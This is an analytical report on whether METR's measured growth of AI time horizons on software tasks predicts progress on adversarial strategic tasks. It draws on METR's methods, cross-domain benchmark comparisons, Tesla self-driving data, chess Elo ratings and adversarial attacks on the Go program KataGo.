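# Does the growth of AI time horizons on software tasks carry over to adversarial strategic tasks?

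## What a time horizon measures, and what an opponent adds

A time horizon measures an AI model's capability in units of human working time. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. The longest horizon of any available model on software tasks has doubled every few months, and forecasters put a lot of weight on that growth. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, called METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin thinks the series is almost no evidence for such extrapolation, partly because the tasks are so unlike real work.

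An opponent in a negotiation, a competitor in a market or the defender of a computer network wants a different outcome from the model and responds to what it does, whereas a bug in a program does not change while the model looks for it. It may also take months to tell whether an early move was good. The software trend alone is therefore not enough to determine whether time horizons grow as fast on these adversarial tasks. Part of the difficulty is that time horizons are measured on the assumption that a task has a fixed length.

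### How METR computes a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks and measures their length by how long they take people. Sixty-six are single steps that take between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take between a minute and thirty hours. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench that take eight hours each. Fixing a faulty input file for a molecular simulation is a nine-minute task, and making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster is an eight-hour one.

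Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. Failed attempts are excluded, and on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

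Next, each model attempts every task several times inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and keeps it working in a loop. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task; METR now makes six, according to its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, a run succeeds if it reaches a pass mark that represents human performance.

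A logistic curve then relates a model's success to the length of the task:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR fits the model's two parameters, h and β, to its results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) by exp(β).

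Take β = 0.6, a realistic value. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the curve gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the horizon. Such a model fails one in seven tasks that take a person fifteen minutes and still completes nearly a quarter of those that take eight hours.

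The same curve yields the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times out of five. Those odds are four to one, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With a slope β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or a factor of five. The two-hour model therefore has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, at the steep end of that range.

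The horizon shrinks far more at higher levels of reliability. If the curve held that far out, a 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 36 seconds for the model with a two-hour 50% horizon. METR does not publish such figures because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the estimate. Still, where an opponent can turn one mistake into a loss, a 50% horizon overstates what the model can do.

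### What the number leaves out

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The problems in a long contest also build on each other in this way.

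A time horizon depends heavily on whose task times are used to calculate it. On a small set of METR's own code repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the success of AI models matched the contractors' times better. The maintainers had context, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* defines, in its first version, as information that experienced employees use and that the task description does not contain. A negotiator who has faced the same counterpart for ten years also has a lot of context.

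Task length is also only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's time horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. The outcome varied from run to run only on the rest. So even on software tasks, which have no opponent, much of the outcome depends on something other than how long the task takes people.

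### The trend on software

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that between those dates the 50% horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Because the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate, β stayed roughly constant while h grew, so the curve moved towards longer tasks without much change in shape.

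Growth has been faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the trend using Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks. Time horizons still doubled every 196 days across the full series, but they doubled every 131 days among models from 2023 onwards and every 89 days among those from 2024 onwards.

These figures depend partly on which tasks are in the suite. The post-2023 doubling time is 131 days on the newer suite, but it was 165 days on the old one. Doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by about seven in a year, compared with about 3.3 under the old trend of doubling every seven months.

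The horizons of individual models are much less certain, especially the long ones. In METR's January table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had begun to solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Also, only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more have measured human times.

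In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page. Since then, it has warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

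The rate at which horizons grow is therefore more trustworthy than their level, meaning how long a model's horizon is now. If a suite's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but these errors are correlated across models and largely cancel in the trend. Kwa and colleagues say they are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. METR also reports similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels.

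### What an opponent changes

Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real work. Software can score every task, which rules out most questions of judgment. None of the tasks involves interaction with other autonomous agents; competing or coordinating with others, they write, "seems likely to increase task difficulty". Few require careful use of a limited resource. Few penalize mistakes, whereas real work often demands high reliability. Finally, the task environments, unlike real ones, mostly do not change on their own.

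The second item names opponents, but adding an opponent usually introduces other items on the list too. A rival who moves while the model is working makes the environment dynamic, one who exploits errors makes the task punishing, and one who competes for the same money or time makes resources scarce. An opponent need not rule out automatic scoring, since a computer can score a game of chess.

The suite includes five tasks in which the model writes code that must be robust to an adversary. Kwa and colleagues still class none of their tasks as interaction with another agent, which is fair, because writing code to resist an adversary is different from facing one who changes tactics during the task.

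In this report, an adversarial strategic task is one with an adaptive opponent and delayed feedback. The opponent's aims conflict with the model's task, and its choices depend on what the model does. The result of a decision becomes clear only long after the model makes it, so success requires planning over many moves.

An adapting opponent and delayed feedback can each occur without the other. Repeated rock-paper-scissors has an adapting opponent, but each result is immediate. Choosing a research direction may involve no opponent, yet it can take years to find out that the choice was wrong. A company that cuts its prices to drive out a competitor faces both, because the competitor responds and the company learns only much later whether the cut was worth it. Most software tasks in METR's suite have neither feature, or only a little delay within a single session. So if models do badly at running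 a company against rivals, comparing that result with software tasks alone cannot show whether the opponent or the delay is responsible.

Feedback can be delayed but still clear. A chess player who loses after forty moves knows the result, but not which move lost the game. By contrast, a researcher may wait years and then find colleagues still arguing over whether the project succeeded. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Games against an opponent can at least avoid the first problem by producing an undisputed winner.

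### Three ways the growth could go

Time horizons on adversarial tasks might grow at the same rate as those on software tasks, but from a lower level. This would happen if an opponent made every task harder by the same factor, whatever its length. Suppose an opposed task is as hard as an unopposed one sixteen times as long. Then log₂ t in the formula gains a constant 4, and a model with a two-hour software horizon has a horizon of seven and a half minutes against an opponent. The doubling time does not change, but adversarial horizons lag software horizons by four doublings, which is 28 months at the old software pace and about 17 months at the pace that METR measured for models since 2023.

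Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in METR's suite on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, novelty and a dynamic environment. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance on these tasks improved at a similar pace as on the less messy ones, with no sign of a plateau. This supports the expectation that the software trend will carry over to adversarial tasks, but only weakly, because none of the tasks had an opponent.

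Adversarial horizons could also grow more slowly than software horizons. In a longer contest, an opponent has more turns in which to find a weakness and early errors have more time to do damage, so the penalty would rise with length. If each doubling of an opposed task added as much difficulty as two doublings of an unopposed one, the term log₂ t in the formula would become 2 log₂ t, with times counted in multiples of some short reference task. The horizon's doubling time would then double, for instance from 131 days to 262. Over three years, the software horizon would grow about 330-fold and the adversarial horizon about 18-fold. The gap would keep widening, so a fixed delay would not describe it.

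The remaining possibility is that adversarial tasks have no well-defined growth rate, because the opponent sets the difficulty. METR's formula needs a human completion time that depends only on the task. A one-hour game of chess takes an hour whether the opponent is a beginner or the world champion, but a good player would easily beat the beginner and have almost no chance against the champion, so the length of the game doesn't show how difficult it is.

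The extreme case is a symmetrical game, without draws, between two copies of the same model. Each copy wins half the time at every length of game, so the fitted slope β is zero and every task length qualifies as the 50% horizon. Something similar could happen in network security. If attackers and defenders both move to better models each year, the attackers' success rate might stay flat while both sides become much more capable, and a horizon fitted to those results would show no growth.

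Holding the opponent constant solves part of this problem. An experimenter can pick one opponent, time the skilled people who beat it, and run successive models against it. The opponent may still adapt within a game, as long as it starts every game with the same skill and no memory of earlier ones. METR's method then works again, but the horizon it yields is specific to that opponent. Against a stronger opponent, the horizon would be shorter and might grow at a different rate.

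A single poor score by a current model is compatible with all of these outcomes, so a list of contests that models lose does little to distinguish them. Telling a lower level from a slower rate requires several generations of models, human times for the same tasks, and an opponent of constant strength. To test whether a rate exists at all, researchers need to change the opponent and see whether the growth rate stays the same.

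## METR's comparison of software with other domains

METR has two sets of evidence on whether the growth of time horizons depends on the kind of task. The first comes from sorting the tasks in its own suite, and the second from results that other groups had published in areas such as mathematics, science and computer use. Both cover several generations of models and include at least rough figures for how long the tasks take humans. Because neither includes an adaptive opponent of constant strength, they can show whether the software trend holds in other subjects but not whether it holds against an adversary.

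For forecasting, a difference in how fast time horizons grow matters much more than a difference in their current length. Kwa and colleagues give an example using o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 with a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. Halving o1's horizon would delay the forecast date by one doubling, about 0.6 years, whereas making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

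### Messy tasks in METR's own suite

Two contractors and a researcher at METR recorded which of the 16 messiness factors were present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. Several of these factors describe ways an opponent can change a task. One applies when the model competes against agents or programs that actively exploit its weaknesses. Another, irreversible mistakes, applies when a fairly weak practitioner, at the 20th percentile of people with the right background, has more than a 20% chance of making an early error that permanently lowers the best possible score. Others cover limited resources, dynamic environments and starting positions that are hard to restore.

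Other factors resemble delayed feedback. In some tasks, the model cannot check its answer as it works. In others, it is hard to tell whether the model's actions or something else caused an effect. But the list also includes properties that have little to do with strategy, such as whether the task comes from real life and whether the model has to modify its own tools.

A task's messiness score is the number of messiness factors, out of 16, that apply to it. The average score is 3.2, and no task scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. A price war between two companies would probably score at least five on the competitive factors alone, because the rival exploits errors, money runs out, the market keeps changing, lost customers are hard to win back, and the effect of a price cut is hard to separate from the effects of other events.

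Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8.1%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that task length did not. The 8.1% figure is a linear approximation, and applying it to writing a research paper would be guesswork because the suite has no tasks that messy.

The evidence that messier tasks improved at a similar pace comes from success rates rather than horizons. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner group. With a slope β of 0.6, a rise from 20% to 60% takes 3.0 doublings of the horizon, and a rise from 10% to 50% takes 3.7. Equal gains in percentage points therefore imply roughly equal growth in horizons, and perhaps slightly faster growth for a group that started with a very low success rate.

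This is fairly good evidence that messiness in general lowers AI performance without changing how fast it improves. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of opponents, because the score gives one point to a task where errors are exploited, just as it does to a task with a real-life source. A slower trend on the few competitive tasks might therefore not show up in the average. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, and the suite has very few that are both short and messy.

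Kwa and colleagues say they chose the factors partly because they expected these to be difficult for current models. This could exaggerate the effect of messiness, and it makes the score less reliable for models released long before or after the analysis.

Changes that make a task harder for people may not make it harder for a model. In one experiment, the researchers modified a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents. They replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and gave less information about where to look. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. This was only one task, but it suggests that an opponent who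 makes a task harder for people may not make it harder for a model by the same amount.

The transcripts of the models' attempts give more direct hints, including Kwa and colleagues' observation that newer models did much better than their predecessors on tasks that involve defeating an opposing strategy. They did not report a time horizon or growth rate for those tasks. They also found that models struggled when feedback was unclear or resource-intensive to get. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the model to work out a hidden function using such resource-intensive probes.

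Newer models had also become better at recovering from errors. Repeating an action that did not work caused 12 of the 31 failed runs that the researchers examined from a 2023 GPT-4 model, but only 2 of 32 from o1. If better recovery explains much of the growth on software tasks, less of that growth would carry over to tasks where an opponent punishes the first mistake. The messiness analysis includes too few unforgiving tasks to test this.

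### How METR estimated horizons from published scores

In July 2025, METR looked beyond its own suite in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which uses nine existing benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Each had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long people take to do its tasks.

METR's original method needs a result for every task, but most benchmarks publish only an overall percentage for each model. LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, gives separate scores for easy, medium and hard ones. In such cases, METR looked for the horizon h and slope β that made the observed scores most likely.

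A single overall score cannot determine both h and β, so METR assumed that β was 0.6, its average on the original suite. METR then searched for the value of h at which the average predicted success over all the tasks matched the model's actual score. Only one value fits, because a longer horizon always raises the predicted score.

The assumption does little harm near the middle of a benchmark, but it can do a lot near the top. Imagine a benchmark with equal numbers of 5-minute, 20-minute and 80-minute tasks. An older model scores 40% and a newer one scores 90%. Their estimated horizons depend on the slope as follows:

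| Score | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 6.4 hours | 2.4 hours |

The horizon doubled 5.1 times between the two models with a slope of 0.6, but 3.5 times with a slope of 1.2. Both estimates of the newer model's horizon are longer than any task in the benchmark.

Something like this happened on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. When METR tested the approximate method there, the method overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini and made growth look too fast. The approximation worked better on METR's own suite, where its horizons were always within a factor of two of the original ones and usually within 25%.

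Multiple-choice questions needed another correction, because a model can guess. The formula gains a term c for the chance of guessing correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

For a question with four options, c, the chance of guessing correctly, is 1/4, so a model should answer correctly 62.5% of the time, rather than 50%, when the question is exactly at its horizon length. For the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, c is 1/1000.

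The human times are the weakest part of the data. For MATH, a collection of contest problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for the three difficulty levels, based on roughly how long similar problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. For a mock AIME, he divided the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. METR had better data for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where it averaged the times of two experts.

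For some benchmarks, METR also lengthened the human times to account for failed attempts. The adjusted time is the total people would spend if they tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, people succeeded on about 72% of tasks, so the adjustment adds 38% to each task's length. METR did not adjust the times for its own suite, where many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models. This difference in method may make its software horizons look short compared with the others.

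Errors in task length change the measured growth rate if they are proportionally larger for short tasks, but not if they lengthen every task by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues had already found this problem on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, where horizons appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's suite for models from 2024.

The human times probably explain much of the difference. The annotators had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors, who had not spent that time, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes. Weaker models solve mostly the easy repairs, so underestimating the times for those repairs shortened the horizons of older models most and made the trend look too steep. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic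 model from early 2024, had a horizon 7.8 times as long on METR's suite as on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's was slightly shorter on METR's suite.

The human times in the cross-domain study are rough, so a difference between doubling every three months and doubling every five may mean very little. METR calls any single benchmark's result fairly noisy and puts more trust in the overall pattern.

### Similar rates at very different levels

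METR found the following results for models available by mid-2025:

| Domain | Tests | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software |
| Driving | Tesla's self-driving system | Not comparable with the other tests | About 20 months |
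| Questions about videos | Video-MME and others | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR's suite is in the middle of the first group, with horizons of about 100 minutes that had doubled roughly every four months since 2024. On the mock AIME, the doubling time was about three months, so the fast growth is not limited to programming. However, mathematics contests and science exams have a lot in common with METR's tasks, since each problem is self-contained and has an answer that a program can check.

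Computer use is a more interesting comparison because its time horizons were much shorter, at between one and two and a half minutes, compared with around 100 minutes for software. Yet they were growing at a similar rate. In March 2025 the gap was about fifty-fold, or between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

A constant penalty would make time horizons lag without changing their growth rate. In computer use, the penalty may come largely from inaccurate mouse clicks, which the OSWorld paper found in more than 75% of the 550 failed attempts it examined. The model's plan was often sound, but it clicked in the wrong place. METR notes that this might not explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites in which the model can read the structure of the page. A model only has to master clicking once, whereas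 an opponent may keep finding new weaknesses as the model improves. The constant penalty in computer use is therefore not a strong reason to expect the penalty from an opponent to stay constant.

The computer-use trend is also less certain than it looks in the table, because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume the slope. METR says that OSWorld is the only domain in the comparison with short horizons, and that it does not know whether such domains generally catch up or stagnate.

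Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also stresses that time horizons can differ widely across domains. When it wrote about METR's trend in 2025, the best system on OSWorld completed 42.5% of tasks, although people typically need less than two minutes for each. Yet models could quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read. Like Kwa and colleagues, Epoch AI puts more weight on the doubling time than on the current horizon.

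### The slow growth of self-driving

Time horizons grew at similar rates in every domain except driving, which was also the only domain whose data did not come from a benchmark. The driving data describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which drives the car under a person's supervision. METR counted an hour of driving without control returning to the human driver as success on an hour-long task.

METR calculated the 50% horizon for driving from the average distance between disengagements, which it converted to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If disengagements occur at a constant rate and the average time between them is m, the chance of driving for a time t without one is exp(−t/m). That chance is one half when t = m ln 2, or about 0.69m. An average of 100 minutes between disengagements would therefore give a 50% horizon of about 69 minutes.

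The time horizon of Tesla's system grew by 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, it would become 3.5 times as long in three years, whereas a horizon that doubles every four months would become 512 times as long. If adversarial horizons grew as slowly as that of Tesla's system, the software trend would be almost useless for predicting them.

Driving has some of the features that make contests difficult. Other road users react to the car, the situation keeps changing, and a single mistake can have severe consequences. But other drivers mostly want to avoid a collision, so they are not opponents the way a rival negotiator is. Tesla's system is also a specialised product, unlike the general-purpose models in the other domains. Its slow progress might therefore come from the task, the system or the company's choices, and one data series is not enough to distinguish these causes.

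The data are poor. They come from a website that combines surveys with reports from two tracking apps, so they depend on which drivers take part and where they choose to use the system. METR says drivers may switch it on only in conditions they know it can handle. If they try harder roads as the system improves, the average distance between disengagements will understate its progress.

METR's bigger concern is that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but does not publish the data needed for a comparison. The slow trend may therefore reflect Tesla more than autonomous driving in general. It shows that not every AI system's horizon doubles every few months, but it doesn't establish that interaction with other agents slows growth.

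### When length does not predict difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for models. METR therefore excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope β below 0.25. At that slope, a model still has a predicted 27% chance of succeeding at a task 16 times as long as its horizon, and a small error in the scores can change the estimated horizon a lot.

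Questions about videos failed the test. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If its accuracy kept falling at that rate, it would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That would give the model a time horizon of over 16 hours, but it wouldn't show that the model could do 16 hours of demanding human work.

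One possible explanation is that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant material. METR checked this with CG-Bench, whose creators marked the parts of each video needed to answer the question. METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 3,000 questions and found that even the length of the relevant footage had little or no effect on success. Each doubling lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.1-point fall to a 0.3-point rise.

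METR suspects that answering a question about a longer video does not take more steps. A person can also skip through the footage, so the length of a video is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer.

The amount of money at stake was no better as a measure. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, o1's success had no significant relationship with the job's price range. This surprised METR, because the skills SWE-Lancer requires seem close to those in METR's own suite.

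Adversarial tasks could easily have the same problem. A game between two copies of the same model would fail METR's test because its slope is zero. A researcher who plots a model's success against the length of a game or the value of a deal therefore needs to check the slope before estimating a horizon.

Even in a domain where models clearly do worse on tasks that take humans longer, that relationship can disappear as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, human time predicted the difficulty of a question well for the older GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions correctly. METR could not reliably measure time horizons for the best models on this benchmark. A raw success rate would have been more informative, even though it does not translate into human working time.

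### Inferring human times from model results

Collecting human times for every new domain is expensive. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, propose to infer them from the results of the models themselves. Their method uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to work out the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of the people who answer them. The probability that a model solves a task is

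P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model with θ equal to b has a 50% chance of success. Liu and colleagues estimate all three from a table of which models solved which tasks. About half the entries were available, which they found was enough.

The resulting difficulty scale has no natural unit, so they anchored it to human time using the tasks from METR's suite. Difficulty rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of human time. The linear fit explained 81% of the variation, and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks that take people about 2.26 times as long, so a task two units harder than another should take about five times as long.

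With this conversion, Liu and colleagues could estimate human times for tasks nobody had timed. They applied it to software repairs, machine learning competitions, hacking challenges and GDPval, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. GDPval's tasks are open-ended, so another AI model judged the answers. Liu and colleagues report that the inferred times agreed well with the human times available for software repairs and hacking. Using the best model from each two-month period, they found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

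The agreement is encouraging, but it is less independent than it might seem, because the conversion from difficulty to human time comes from METR's own tasks. It is also weak evidence about differences between domains. The method uses a task's difficulty for models to estimate how long it takes a person, so it can't show that some domains are unusually hard for models relative to the time people need. Suppose a computer-use task takes a person two minutes but is as hard for a model as a 100-minute software task. The method would estimate its human time at about 100 minutes, so the fifty-fold gap would not appear in the results.

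Differences in growth would also be hard to see, because the formula uses a single number, θ, for a model's ability on all tasks. If models improved quickly at software and slowly at negotiation, the formula would fit the results badly, but it would not produce two separate trends. There is some evidence that models share strengths and weaknesses. Kwa and colleagues found that a task that was unusually hard for its length for one model tended to be so for others, with an average correlation of 0.38. With a correlation of that size, growth in one domain could still differ considerably from growth in others. To find out whether it does for adversarial tasks, researchers need human times measured separately from the models' results.

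### Which tasks become benchmarks

METR gives several reasons why its domains are not a fair sample, which makes the similar growth rates across most of them less persuasive. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to use for reinforcement learning. Researchers may also publish benchmarks in areas where models are about to improve. A collection of existing benchmarks would then contain too many fast-growing domains and could miss slow progress elsewhere.

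METR expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in every domain, but it does not know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. The driving data cannot show which, because METR's comparison includes no driving benchmark. The comparison also leaves out large parts of the economy. The benchmarks hardly test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

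Benchmarks leave out context, among other things. Epoch AI uses email as an example. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, and models can produce a plausible one in seconds, yet people still write their own. The model may lack context such as what was said in an earlier conversation, when its user is free or whether the user wants the job on offer. Many strategic tasks depend on such context, especially when the other side has it and the model does not.

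METR's comparison gives some reason to expect adversarial horizons to grow at a rate similar to software's, but from a lower level. Computer use and the messier tasks in METR's suite both followed that pattern. But the comparison covers cheap, automatically scored tasks, and none of its domains has an opponent who plans against the model. I would therefore expect similar results even if opponents slowed growth considerably. The study mentions such contests only in a footnote, which cites researcher Tamay Besiroglu's observation that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years.

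## Chess, Go and poker

Chess, Go and poker have a much longer record of machine progress than most adversarial tasks, and machines overtook people at them at different times. METR dates the first superhuman program to 1997 in chess (IBM's Deep Blue), 2016 in Go (Google DeepMind's AlphaGo) and between 2017 and 2019 in poker (Libratus and Pluribus). METR attributes the later date for Go to its much larger number of possible positions. Poker programs also have to account for hidden cards.

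METR uses these dates to show that a small change in the type of task can greatly change how well AI does compared with people. All three are competitive games with fixed rules and an undisputed result, yet about twenty years separate the first date from the last. Each date marks only when a program passed the best players, so the dates don't give a rate of improvement. A program could have passed them late because it started at a low level, improved slowly or had few people working on it.

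### What a time horizon of years could mean

Besiroglu's remark that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years makes more sense as a claim about thinking time than about the length of a game, which is usually a few hours. A grandmaster who has three minutes for each move will lose to a top engine. With a day for each move, the same grandmaster would see more and blunder less. The engine's time horizon could then be the thinking time at which the grandmaster would score 50% against it.

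METR's usual method could not measure a top chess engine's time horizon, because it relies on timing people's successes, and an unaided person almost never succeeds against such an engine. An experimenter also could not ask someone to think about one game for years. Extra time would probably stop helping at some point, because a person can keep only so many variations in mind. If a grandmaster never reached a 50% success rate, however long they had, the engine would have no finite time horizon.

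### Elo ratings and the time-horizon curve

Chess players avoid this problem by measuring strength against opponents. The Elo system gives every player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − S)/400))

Here R is the player's rating, S is the opponent's, and P is the player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 64%, a lead of 200 to 76% and a lead of 400 to 91%. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction.

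The Elo formula for expected score is the same logistic curve that METR fits to software tasks, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's length. If a skilled person gains k Elo points each time their thinking time doubles, a model's expected score against them follows METR's curve, with their thinking time t in place of task length and a slope β of k × ln(10)/400, or about k/174. METR's average slope of 0.6 would correspond to a gain of 104 Elo points per doubling.

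An engine's time horizon depends heavily on the value of k. Suppose an engine is rated 800 points above a grandmaster who thinks for three minutes a move. If each doubling of thinking time is worth 100 points, the grandmaster needs eight doublings to catch up, or about 13 hours a move. A 40-move game would take roughly three working months. If each doubling is worth only 50 points, the grandmaster needs sixteen doublings, and the same game would take about 65 working years. Besiroglu's "years" is plausible on these assumptions, but so are much shorter and much longer horizons.

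### When the opponent improves too

The Elo formula also shows what happens when both sides get better. Let A be a model's ability and B its opponent's, both in the units of a time horizon. If A doubles every four months and B every six, then after t months A has doubled t/4 times and B t/6 times. The model's advantage, A/B, has therefore doubled

t/4 − t/6 = t/12

times, or once every 12 months. More generally, if the two doubling times are D₁ for the model and D₂ for the opponent, the doubling time D of the advantage is given by 1/D = 1/D₁ − 1/D₂. When the two are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the advantage never grows.

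The table gives the expected score of a model whose ability doubles every four months, starting level with its opponent and assuming a slope β of 0.6:

| Time elapsed | Opponent never improves | Opponent doubles every 6 months | Opponent doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 86% | 65% | 50% |
| 2 years | 97% | 77% | 50% |
| 3 years | 99.5% | 86% | 50% |

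The model improves by the same amount in every column. After three years its ability is 512 times what it was, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that it had made no progress. If the opponent improved faster than the model, the model's score would fall. Predicting who will win next year therefore requires both growth rates.

All of this assumes that a single number can describe each side's strength, and that assumption can fail badly.

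### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that can play at a superhuman level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat it. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders that it did not make in ordinary play, rather than by playing Go well.

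A 97% score corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points. Ratings based only on their games against KataGo would place the attackers far above the best human players, but they were not that strong. Elo ratings predict results well when a player who beats a strong opponent can also beat weaker ones. The attackers had found a weakness in one kind of opponent, so their results against KataGo did not predict how they would do against a competent person.

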